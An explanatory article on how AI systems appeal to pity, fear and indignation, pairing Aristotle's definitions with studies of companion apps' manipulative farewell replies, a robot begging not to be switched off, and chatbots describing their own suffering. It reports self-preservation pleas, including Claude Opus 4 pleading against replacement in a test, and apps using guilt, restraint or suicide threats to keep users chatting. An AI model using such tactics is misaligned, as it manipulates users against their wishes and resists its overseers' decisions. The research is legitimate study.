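# How AI systems use appeals to pity, fear and indignation

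## What pity, fear and indignation are, and how an appeal to them works

An emotional appeal is a part of a message meant to make the receiver feel a particular emotion and so reach a judgement or act. Lawyers, charities, politicians and swindlers have made such appeals since antiquity, and AI systems now make them too. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, write pleas and warnings. Speech software copies the voice of a frightened relative, and social media ranking programs pick out posts that make people angry. Three emotions matter most here: pity for someone who suffers, fear of a coming harm, and indignation at people who prosper without deserving it. Indignation easily turns into plain anger.

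*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives a small example. In an experiment in May 2025, American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a program called Jessie, then sent a farewell such as "I'm going to head off now". In one version of the experiment, Jessie answered, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers had taken the line from companion apps, chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. People who received it stayed in the conversation longer, on average, than people to whom Jessie wished a calm and peaceful day.

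Pity is the obvious reason people stayed, since the program's reply described it as being in need, but some may have stayed because leaving seemed rude, because the reply annoyed them and they wanted to say so, or because they were curious what the next reply would be. Whenever an AI system's emotional message seems to have worked, the effect may have come from the emotion or from something else in the message. Telling which requires some idea of what each emotion is, what causes it, and how it affects a person's judgement.

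### Aristotle's definitions

Much later work starts from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, written more than 2,300 years ago for people who had to speak in courts and assemblies. Aristotle identified three means of persuasion in a speech: the speaker's character, the argument, and the hearer's emotional state (pathos in Greek). He defined emotions as feelings that "so change men as to affect their judgements" and that bring pain or pleasure. For example, a juror who feels friendly towards the accused thinks he did little or no wrong, while a hostile juror thinks the opposite.

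For each emotion, Aristotle asks what state of mind people are in when they feel it, whom they feel it towards, and on what grounds. A speaker needs all three answers to arouse the emotion. To make people angry, for example, a speaker must know who is already upset, whom they are ready to blame, and what counts as an insult.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, in W. Rhys Roberts's translation, defines fear as "a pain or disturbance due to a mental picture" of a coming harm that could ruin or hurt us. The harm has to seem close. Everyone knows that they will die, Aristotle remarks, but few worry about it because death is not at hand. We fear people who have both the power and the will to hurt us. People who think themselves safe feel no fear, and neither do people who have given up, since fear needs some faint hope of escape. That is why it "sets us thinking what can be done". Aristotle therefore advises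 a speaker who wants to frighten an audience to point out that the harm has already come to people like them, or to stronger people, from a source and at a time that nobody expected.

Aristotle defines pity as pain at a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. So people who are completely ruined feel no pity, because they suppose that nothing worse can happen to them, and neither do people who think their luck will never turn. People who believe that nobody is good cannot feel pity either, because they think everyone deserves what they get. People pity those who resemble them in age, character or station, and they pity acquaintances more readily than close kin. In a story Aristotle repeats, Amasis did not weep when he watched his son go to his death, but wept when he saw a friend begging. His son's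 fate was terrible, and terror drives out pity. Speakers who use gesture, tone and dress are good at arousing pity because they put the disaster before their hearers' eyes, and a victim's clothes or last words have the same effect.

People thus feel pity when a misfortune they would fear for themselves threatens someone else. Yet the two emotions compete within one person, so a message that frightens its reader badly enough may keep the reader from pitying anyone else.

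Aristotle defines indignation as pain at the sight of undeserved good fortune, and considers it the emotion most directly opposed to pity. People feel it about wealth, office and connections but not about virtue, since nobody is indignant with a man for being just. The newly rich provoke more of it than those with old wealth, because what people seem always to have had looks like it belongs to them. Those who feel indignation are honest people who hate injustice of any kind, or people who think they deserve the thing themselves. A servile man is not prone to it, because he believes he deserves nothing. Aristotle distinguishes indignation from envy, which is pain at the prosperity of our equals, whether or not they deserve it.

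Modern English speakers often blur indignation with anger, but Aristotle distinguishes them. He defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. It is always directed at a particular person, and the thought of getting even brings some pleasure. Indignation requires neither a slight nor a wrongdoer. For example, neighbours may be indignant when a scoundrel wins the lottery, even though he has done nothing to them. Most modern studies of "outrage" measure hostility towards a supposed wrongdoer, which is much closer to Aristotle's anger than to his indignation.

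One condition for pity is that the suffering seems undeserved, so an opponent can stop it, however great the suffering, by showing that it is deserved. Honest people who feel pain at undeserved suffering feel none at deserved suffering, and may even be glad of it. Aristotle says that no good man grieves over the punishment of murderers. If a defendant weeps in the dock, the prosecutor need not dispute the tears. He only has to show that the man brought his trouble on himself, and then "it will be impossible for the judges to feel pity".

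Aristotle mostly leaves his readers to work out how a speaker should use these definitions. Christof Rapp explains how in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*. If the definition of an emotion lists the conditions under which a person is likely to feel it, a speaker can arouse the emotion by making the hearers think those conditions hold. The speaker can do this without sobbing or changing the subject, by finding features of the case that match the definition and drawing attention to them.

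Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thinks an emotion requires a belief. Rapp describes two readings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions*. On the first, an emotion rests on a judgement, so a person feels fear because they believe that harm is coming. On the second, an appearance is enough. Its defenders point out that Aristotle defines fear in terms of a mental picture and attributes emotions to animals, which presumably lack the reason that belief requires. The second reading is more interesting for AI systems that appeal to pity, because it would allow a person to feel sorry for a program while knowing that it does not suffer.

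### One eviction told three ways

In an invented case, Ana Reyes, 61, has rented the same flat for nineteen years and had never paid late before this March, when she broke her hip on the building's stairs, lost her wages and fell two months behind. A company that bought the building in January, with help from a city grant for affordable housing, has told her to leave by the end of the month and plans to let the flat again at almost twice the rent. Every other tenant in the building has the same lease. A volunteer, or a chatbot working from the volunteer's instructions, will ask a neighbour to sign a petition against the eviction.

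A version of the story meant to arouse pity begins with the hip and the nineteen years of rent, describes the half-packed boxes in her hallway, and mentions that she fell on the stairs the neighbour climbs every day.

A version of the story meant to frighten a neighbour needs few details about Ms Reyes herself. The same company owns the neighbour's flat, and the lease is the same. After one illness and two missed payments, the neighbour would get the same letter, perhaps next month, and it has already been sent to a woman who had never paid late before. The story ends with the petition, because a neighbour who sees no way out will despair instead of signing.

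To arouse indignation, the volunteer focuses on the company. It has owned the building for a few months, it took public money meant to keep rents down, and it is about to collect nearly double the rent on a flat it did nothing to improve. The volunteer mentions the broken hip only briefly or leaves it out.

The three tellings differ in what they select and in what they put first. To make the neighbour angry in Aristotle's sense, the volunteer would need a further fact, such as that a named agent of the company laughed at the tenants when they complained. Each telling is also open to a different answer. If the company's lawyer shows that Ms Reyes had the rent in the bank all along, pity for her disappears. Fear weakens a little, since a neighbour who pays on time can feel safer. Indignation remains, because the company is no more deserving of its grant than before.

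A neighbour may also sign the petition without feeling anything, since the misuse of a housing grant is a reason to sign whatever anyone feels about it. The volunteer who counts the signatures cannot tell whether a signer was moved or only informed.

### What a felt emotion does to a judgement

Psychologists developed a similar view in the twentieth century, called appraisal theory. An appraisal is a person's evaluation, often very quick, of what an event means for their own concerns, including whether it matters, whether it helps or harms, who is responsible and what can be done about it. The emotion follows from the evaluation and only indirectly from the event, so the same redundancy notice can frighten one employee and relieve another. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, links the psychologist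 Richard Lazarus's version of the theory to Aristotle's view that emotion depends on reason. In Lazarus's version, thinking produces emotions, which then affect thinking.

That second step is harder to explain, and Aristotle never addresses it directly. One answer is that emotions affect what people notice. In Rapp's example, a member of an assembly who is afraid is likely to pay more attention to threats and risks and to judge less confidently. The facts are the same, but the hearer dwells on some and passes over others. Ms Reyes's neighbour, once afraid, rereads the clause about late payment and forgets about the grant.

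Another answer concerns how carefully people think. Dow (2018), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, notes that a large psychological literature, in the tradition of Petty and Cacioppo, treats emotion as one of the "peripheral" routes to persuasion. On these routes, people rely on something easier than weighing the arguments, as they would on the direct route, such as a liking for the speaker or a gut feeling. If emotion works this way, an emotional audience should find a weak argument nearly as convincing as a strong one. Aristotle's account gives less reason to expect this, since he holds that the feeling itself depends on what the hearer thinks about the case. An experimenter could test the difference by giving two groups the same moving story, with strong arguments for one group and weak arguments for the other.

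Emotions also change which action seems fitting. Anger by definition includes the aim of revenge, and fear makes people look for a way out. The classicist William Fortenbaugh, whose classification *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* adopts, calls these emotions practical and places indignation among those that have no such goal. Perhaps that is why campaigners who begin with somebody's undeserved luck so often end by naming a culprit, since an indignant person can fume without doing anything, while an angry one wants to act. Rapp cautions that Aristotle's speaker aims at a judgement, which is not yet a decision to act. A juror's verdict settles the case, but a neighbour who agrees that an eviction is unjust still has to decide whether to do something about it.

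### Fair appeals and manipulative ones

Philosophers usually contrast rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the receiver can examine, with manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the receiver's reasoning. An old tradition treats emotional appeals as manipulation. ICAR's *Pathos 1*, an encyclopaedia entry from a French language-research laboratory, collects Roman statements of this view. Cicero held that people decide far more questions by hate, love, hope or fear than by reality or law. Quintilian thought the orator's particular task began where he had to do violence to the judges' minds and draw them away from the truth. The entry also notes that teachers of rhetoric had courses to sell, so they may have exaggerated the power of these appeals. But Aristotle too, in another part of the *Rhetoric*, compared moving a judge to anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before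 using it.

Logic textbooks list the appeal to pity and the appeal to fear as fallacies, arguments that persuade without supporting their conclusion. For example, a student who asks for a higher mark because a fail would break his mother's heart has told the examiner nothing about his essay. The usual reply is that such an appeal is fallacious only when the emotion has no bearing on what the hearer must decide. If the same student applies to a hardship fund, distress at home is part of what the trustees have to consider. When the emotion does bear on the decision, appealing to it may be the best way to make the hearer take a relevant fact seriously. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* gives the example of pity for a starving child, which can make people consider something they would otherwise have overlooked.

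The reply seems right, but it doesn't explain how to recognise the appeals that do manipulate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses three proposals. The first is that every influence that is not strictly rational is manipulation. Few people would accept this, because it would cover showing someone a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body, or asking them to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence, but the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on. The third proposal, which Noggle himself put forward in 1996, is that emotions should suit the situation and a manipulator tries to make someone's emotions fall short of that standard. Iago does this when he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions.

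By that test, the version of the Reyes case that appeals to fear is fair if the company can evict the neighbour on the same terms, but manipulative if the volunteer knows the company has promised in writing to leave the other tenants alone.

The test does not cover every case. Nagging and emotional blackmail put pressure on a person without necessarily producing any unsuitable emotion, and most people would still call them manipulation. A speaker can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. Some hold that the influencer must regard the emotion as unsuitable, others that it must be unsuitable in fact. The second version is much easier to apply to AI systems, because an outsider can look at the situation, but nobody can say with confidence what a chatbot regards as suitable, or whether it regards anything that way. Jessie's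 plea is an easy case because De Freitas and colleagues had fixed the sentence in advance for everyone in that group, so it was no evidence that the program needed anybody.

### Five links from message to lasting change

An appeal can be fair and fail, or be thoroughly manipulative and succeed. For it to have its full effect, five things have to happen, and different evidence bears on each:

1. The message contains an appeal. A reader can find the broken hip and the half-packed boxes in the text.
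2. The person feels the emotion. Here researchers mostly have to ask the neighbour, who may not know or may not say.
3. The judgement changes, so that the neighbour now thinks the eviction wrong, or thinks it more wrong than before.
4. The person acts, in this case by signing.
5. The change lasts, and the neighbour is of the same mind a month later.

The chain can break at any link. A neighbour may weep over Ms Reyes and still think the company acted within its rights. A later link can also occur without the earlier ones. Someone may sign only to get the volunteer off the doorstep, so treating every signature as a result of pity would overstate pity's effect. A count of emotional phrases in a chatbot's replies is evidence about only the first link.

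Research on these links often reports Cohen's d and odds ratios. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 20 of 100 neighbours sign after the pitiful telling and 10 of 100 after the bare facts, the odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, and the odds ratio is 2.25, although only twice as many people signed.

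Mediation analysis uses statistics to try to show that a message changed behaviour by arousing a particular feeling. The analyst checks whether the message raised the feeling and then whether, among people who got the same message, those who felt it more strongly were more likely to act. The second check is weak because an experimenter can randomly assign which version of a story people hear, but not how sorry they feel. The neighbours who felt sorriest for Ms Reyes may be the ones who would have signed anyway.

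## Companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye

Jessie's plea was one of five messages that De Freitas and colleagues took from companion apps and tested on volunteers. Goodbyes interested them because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to leave, while the company may want them to stay. A company that earns more the longer people chat loses a little revenue whenever a conversation ends, and a goodbye gives its app a chance to send one more message first.

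Some users say goodbye to a companion app even though they could just close the window. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11 to 20% of users did so, depending on the data set, while the paper's discussion section gives a figure of nearly a quarter. The share rose steeply after long conversations, to more than half on some apps. A plea that answers a goodbye is therefore more likely to reach users after a long conversation than after a short one.

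### What the apps send back

The researchers used simulated users to hold 200 short conversations with each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye drawn at random from a prepared list, and the researchers kept the app's reply. Each conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat so that no app could draw on an earlier one. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, which offer many characters, the researchers chose popular ones at random. Two of the researchers then read all 1,200 replies separately and agreed on nearly every one.

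They counted 374 replies as manipulative and sorted them into six tactics. Some replies used more than one, so the numbers below add up to more than 374:

1. Premature exit (128 replies) makes the user feel that they are leaving too soon.
2. Emotional neglect (79) implies that the user's departure hurts the chatbot. "I exist solely for you" belongs here.
3. Emotional pressure to respond (74) presses the user with questions, such as "Why? Are you going somewhere?"
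4. Fear of missing out, or FOMO (58), dangles a reward for staying. One chatbot's reply mentioned a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it.
5. Physical or coercive restraint (50) describes the character as holding the user back, for instance by the arm.
6. Ignoring the user's intent to exit (12) means carrying on as if there had been no goodbye.

Emotional neglect is the only tactic that clearly invites pity, because it alone presents the program as suffering. It appeared in about 8% of the farewells on the five apps that used any of these tactics.

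The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness, produced none. The researchers report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including its 200 farewells lowers the average to 31%. An early abstract gave 43%. That count may have left out Chai, since PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.ai average 43.4%. In the announcement of a webinar in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues wrote of "over one-third", which agrees with the 37.4% figure.

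The researchers take Flourish as a sign that a company's aims shape what its app sends. That is plausible, but it rests on a single app, and they say that nobody outside the companies knows how the messages arise. A developer may have told the model to discourage users from leaving, or training may have rewarded replies that kept people chatting. The model may also have picked up the behavior from the stories and chat logs it learned from. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of "dark pattern" that doesn't require intent. It includes any interface that steers choices or information in ways that benefit the designer and harm the user's welfare.

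### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The audit showed what apps send, the first of the five links from message to lasting change. On 24 May 2025, De Freitas and colleagues ran the experiment with Jessie, which they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to test whether the messages change what people do. After fifteen minutes, the 1,161 participants saw a notice that the required time was over and were asked to choose one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied with one of six messages chosen at random.

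After that, participants could press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't tell participants beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money. They did not test the rarest of the six tactics, which was to ignore the goodbye.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Cohen's d for messages |
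|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 | |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Emotional pressure | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
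| Restraint | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |

All five replies kept people longer than the control did, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The plea that invites pity was the weakest of the five, whether measured in messages, seconds or words. The strongest reply offers one more sentence and makes no appeal to pity, fear or indignation.

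The researchers report in their abstract that manipulative farewells raised engagement by "up to 14x". That number is large largely because people who got the control message sent so few further messages, about 23 per hundred people. Those who got "one more thing" sent 360 per hundred. That is 15.7 times as many, an increase of 14.7 times the control figure, which is probably where the 14 comes from. The increase amounts to between three and four messages per person. The same farewell multiplied engagement by six when measured in seconds and by seven when measured in words.

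The needy plea added an average of 0.7 messages and 26 seconds per person. This quadrupled the number of messages only because people in the control group sent so few. If they had averaged two messages each, the same increase would have been about a third. Cohen's d is a better guide here because it doesn't depend on how close the base is to zero. By that measure, the plea's effect was between small and medium, and the effect of "one more thing" was well above large. The averages also don't show how unevenly people reacted. For the plea, the standard deviation was more than twice the average, which suggests that many people sent nothing while a few sent a good deal.

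Some of the gap may have little to do with emotion. The control message is a complete goodbye and needs no answer. "I want to say one more thing" signals that another message is coming, so leaving then means leaving mid-conversation, and three of the other replies contain questions. A second control message, friendly but ending in an ordinary question about the person's evening, would have shown how many people reply to Jessie just because they were asked a question. The participants also said goodbye because a notice told them to. Some may have had nothing better to do, which would make them easier to keep in the chat than a user who has somewhere to be.

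### What kept people talking

The researchers considered four feelings that might explain the result. After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the conversation. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis. As described earlier, this method is limited because researchers can't assign feelings at random.

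Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing" on all three measures. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and more words after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers infer that angry people sent a quick retort and left. They connect this with reactance, the urge to defend a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any of the five replies.

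Judging by the statistics, people who read the needy plea "I need you" were less curious about what else Jessie might write, and that shortened their stay. A newer result in the webinar announcement of April 2026 fits this finding. Curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate, which De Freitas and colleagues call a cognitive defence.

So the one reply that presented the program as suffering kept people in the conversation a little longer, and guilt did not explain the effect. Pity may still have played a part, because the researchers never measured it. Their three guilt statements covered remorse about trying to end the conversation, guilt about doing so, and a wish to apologise, all of which concern the participant's own conduct. A participant could have felt sorry for Jessie without feeling at fault, and so given all three statements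 a low score.

According to the Harvard Gazette, some participants reported guilt, even though guilt did not explain the effect, and others were angry or felt creeped out. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback, found more guilt after one unconventional style than after a polite one, and some of its participants felt that the chatbot was judging them. The paper also says that too strong an appeal to guilt can provoke reactance, as "I exist solely for you" may have done.

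People's replies are the best evidence of what they were doing. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had replied at least once to Jessie's message. Of those who answered the needy plea, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and 2% showed curiosity. Everyone who answered the "one more thing" message showed curiosity. Restraint, in which Jessie described grabbing the person's arm, drew the most hostility. In that group, 33% were hostile, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?", while 43.5% were polite, including one person who offered to come back after eight in the evening. Across the five tactics, three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

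Politeness was not one of the four feelings that participants rated, so the mediation analysis could not have detected its effect. After several emotional messages, including one about being afraid of being left alone again, one participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough", and added, "You take care of yourself too". That could be pity, or it could be ordinary politeness at the end of a conversation. Another participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". This is close to anger as Aristotle describes it, including the small pleasure of getting even. Both replies counted as further engagement.

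Politeness and irritation are the best-supported explanations for the plea's effect, but pity is also possible. An experimenter could test for pity by asking participants how sorry they felt for Jessie, or by comparing a plea on the program's own behalf with an equally clingy message that mentions no suffering.

### Five minutes, fifteen minutes, and the price to the company

People are often more easily influenced by someone they know better, so the researchers next tested whether the length of the conversation mattered. On 2 to 4 June 2025, they had 1,160 people, representative of the United States population, chat with the companion for either five or fifteen minutes. The companion answered their goodbye with either a neutral farewell or "one more thing". People who got "one more thing" again stayed much longer, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

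Ratings from this experiment also give firmer evidence about curiosity than the mediation analysis. Because the researchers assigned the farewells at random, a difference in average ratings between the groups is an effect of the farewell. On a 100-point scale, curiosity averaged about 68 after "one more thing" and between 50 and 52 after the neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment was about the same in both groups, at 56 to 58. People stayed to find out what Jessie would write and did not expect to enjoy themselves more by staying.

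De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work on a general population after just five minutes, and that nobody should feel immune. His evidence supports this for the "one more thing" tactic, but the five-minute experiment did not include the needy plea, so it can't show whether that plea would work better or worse after a longer acquaintance. The researchers think that messages relying on guilt or obligation might become more effective in longer or more intimate conversations.

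In the last experiment, on 14 June 2025, 1,137 people read a short exchange between a user and an app from an invented company, Companiona. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to warn others about it, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued. This time the control reply was "Okay. That's all for now".

After the needy plea, intention to quit averaged 70 out of 100, against 46 for the control, and intention to speak badly of the app to others averaged 62, against 35. Restraint scored slightly worse than the plea on both. The "One more thing" tactic was no different from the control on any question. Participants were only imagining an app and had no subscription to cancel or companion to lose, so their ratings are weak evidence of what paying customers would do. The ranking of the tactics is still informative, because some volunteers in the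 earlier experiment had reacted the same way without prompting. They found each other on the forum site Reddit, where they described Jessie's farewell as "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive".

A company that followed these results would drop the plea and keep the teaser, which held people longest and offended them least. In a podcast by Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest they are slightly better at it than that. Readers of the Companiona exchange rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than the control, but they did not hold it against the company.

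### Users who already have a companion

One could object that the audit used simulated users with four messages of history, that the experiments' participants had first used the chatbot only minutes before, and that staying a minute longer hardly seems a serious harm.

The researchers argue that the first objection supports their case. If an app sends a clinging reply after four exchanges with a new account, clinging is its ordinary behaviour and doesn't require a long relationship. This fairly answers whether such replies exist, but not how often a user with a year of shared history gets one, because the app would have far more to draw on and its reply might be gentler or much more personal.

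The most useful evidence on the second objection comes from people who have lived with a companion for months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot in their late teens or early twenties, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman told her companion each morning that she loved him. The companion then repeatedly asked whether she really did or only wanted something from him, and she "kept swearing" that she meant it. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying. The companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. His companion was ChatGPT, so such lines are not confined to apps sold as companions.

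These participants said that the pleas worked and that they felt obliged to look after their companions. Guilt had no such effect on the strangers who talked to Jessie, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected, because guilt usually requires an established closeness. The interviews suggest that the fifteen-minute experiment left out the people on whom needy pleas work best.

Other users hesitated but then left. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said its farewell "made me second-guess everything", but the relationship did end. When another woman wanted to break up with a character on Character.ai, she received a message that he would kill himself if she left. The line may have come from the character's design, since a user of the site had modelled him on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The threat frightened her even though, as she put it, "it's not a real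 person". She left anyway, and afterwards she was scared to try such a relationship again.

None of this shows how much the pleas changed behaviour. Chen and Hiniker had no comparison group, and someone who spends an hour reassuring a companion might have spent the same hour with one that never complained. They also recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, and the participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

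The third objection has some experimental support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games, then asked four weeks after the study ended whether they had carried on. In the chatbot group, 14 of 65 people (22%) had, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group. If companions were as hard for everyone to quit as the interviews suggest, the chatbot group should have had the higher rate. But because of the random assignment, people in that group had not chosen to use a companion, and the people at risk may be a minority who did choose one.

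A plea that keeps one user for 26 extra seconds takes little of that person's time, but a million of them would give a company about 7,000 more hours of use. De Freitas and colleagues see the harm in people staying longer than they meant to, under pressure and without enjoying it more. Repetition could also make a small effect matter. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that designs which already lengthen sessions, such as conversation without a natural end, have a stronger effect when social cues lead users to believe the program cares and has intentions. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether repeated pleas matter, in which real users would receive either clinging or plain farewells for several months.

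Staying takes time and can also cost money. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that started arguments and then blocked her. Making up with him used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay to continue.

### What the law covers

De Freitas and colleagues believe that the farewell tactics match what the European Union's AI Act forbids. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques if these materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

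A needy farewell meets only part of this. People did stay when they would otherwise have left. But three quarters of those who wrote back to Jessie repeated that they were leaving, so they still knew what they wanted, and less than two minutes of chat is not significant harm. The threat of suicide is a much stronger case. A company could still argue that nobody designed the line on purpose, though the article also covers systems that have a distorting effect without aiming for one. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as a social situation.

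In the United States, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described dark patterns in 2022 as practices that obscure, subvert or impair consumer autonomy. That description is broad enough to cover an app that pleads with a user not to leave, and it requires no proof of serious harm, but a staff report does not have the force of a statute. Chen and Hiniker point to a case from online dating. Match Group had sent people notices that someone was interested in them to get them to pay for a subscription, and the FTC obtained a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. The comparison is limited because a person who got one of those notices could believe that a real admirer had written, whereas the user of a companion app generally knows that no person is writing.

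Karpas reports that in the two years to August 2026 lawmakers in nearly every state introduced bills on chatbot safety, hundreds in all, and that most of them would require transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told her that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it does not change how they respond. The experiment with Jessie supports Luria. The researchers told every participant at the start that they would be talking to an AI companion, and all five farewells still held them longer than the polite goodbye did.

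## Chatbots and robots that ask for pity for themselves

Seven years before the experiment with Jessie, researchers in Germany had a robot beg people not to switch it off (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*). The researchers told 85 volunteers, nearly all students, that they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each volunteer spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A researcher in another room secretly chose the robot's lines. The robot joked with some volunteers and talked about itself, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as it was. With the others, it only recorded their answers.

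A voice from a loudspeaker then told the volunteers that saving the data would take some time and that they could switch off the robot if they liked. With about half of them, the robot exclaimed, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would "not brighten up again".

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one (2%) of the 42 who heard no plea. The odds ratio is almost 18, but the percentages are a better guide because the ratio would have halved if one more person in the no-plea group had left the robot on. Those who heard the plea and still switched the robot off hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds in the no-plea group.

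The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they did so. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. One man wrote that "as a good human" you do not want to make anything experience fear. A few gave other reasons, such as worry about doing something wrong or curiosity about whether the robot would keep talking.

This is better evidence of pity than anything in the experiment with Jessie, where nobody asked participants about pity. But Horstmann and colleagues compared the frightened plea only with silence. Comparing it with a calm request to be left on would have shown how much the fear added. The six people who respected the robot's will might have done the same if it had asked calmly.

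The hesitation is harder to attribute to pity. People hesitated longest, about 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until its plea, compared with 6 seconds when it had joked. They liked the joking robot more, so sympathy should have made them hesitate longer with that one. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst puzzled people who had seen the robot only as a machine until then.

People can also pity a robot and hurt it anyway. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter urges volunteers to give electric shocks to a "student" who begs them to stop. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated this experiment with a robot as the student. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion and discomfort. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes a similar experiment from 2006 with a virtual human. Nao's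 listeners were under much less pressure, since the loudspeaker only offered them a choice.

Later experiments on switching robots off suggest that the effect of a plea depends on the listener. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) again tested a robot that asks people not to turn it off. People with positive attitudes towards robots complied more often, according to the summary in *It was Tragic* (2025). In the German experiment, too, the plea made no difference to how long people hesitated if they disliked robots. *It was Tragic* also found that participants interpreted an industrial robot's ordinary shutdown movement as a death, even though the robot made no plea.

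### What chatbots write about their own suffering

A researcher wrote Nao's plea, but a large language model can produce a plea without a script. In a test described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model read fictional emails about a plan to replace it. It tended to send pleas to decision-makers when the scenario allowed it.

Such pleas have several possible sources. LLMs learn from human writing, in which people often describe fear, shame and the wish to go on living, and can produce similar text in the first person. Further training then makes them tend to agree with users. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites evidence that this tendency comes partly from people's ratings, because people prefer replies that match what they already believe. A chatbot is therefore likely to confirm a user's belief that it suffers. Users can also give the chatbot a role in which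 suffering is expected.

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of a client in psychotherapy. They asked open questions from a list for human therapists and promised to keep the client "safe, supported and heard". No prompt mentioned a painful history, but the sessions produced the phrase "algorithmic scar tissue". The chatbots described their first training on huge amounts of text as a chaotic childhood, later corrections as punishment, safety tests as betrayal and replacement as a constant threat.

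The researchers then varied the conditions over 525 sessions and gave the chatbots the GAD-7, a seven-question test for anxiety. The scores would count as moderate or severe anxiety in humans in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of those with a therapist in the style of cognitive therapy. No session with a neutral therapist, or one who kept firm boundaries, produced such a score. ChatGPT's answers often suggested anxiety when the questions came one at a time, but its score mostly dropped to zero when it received the whole questionnaire at once, which it frequently identified as a known test.

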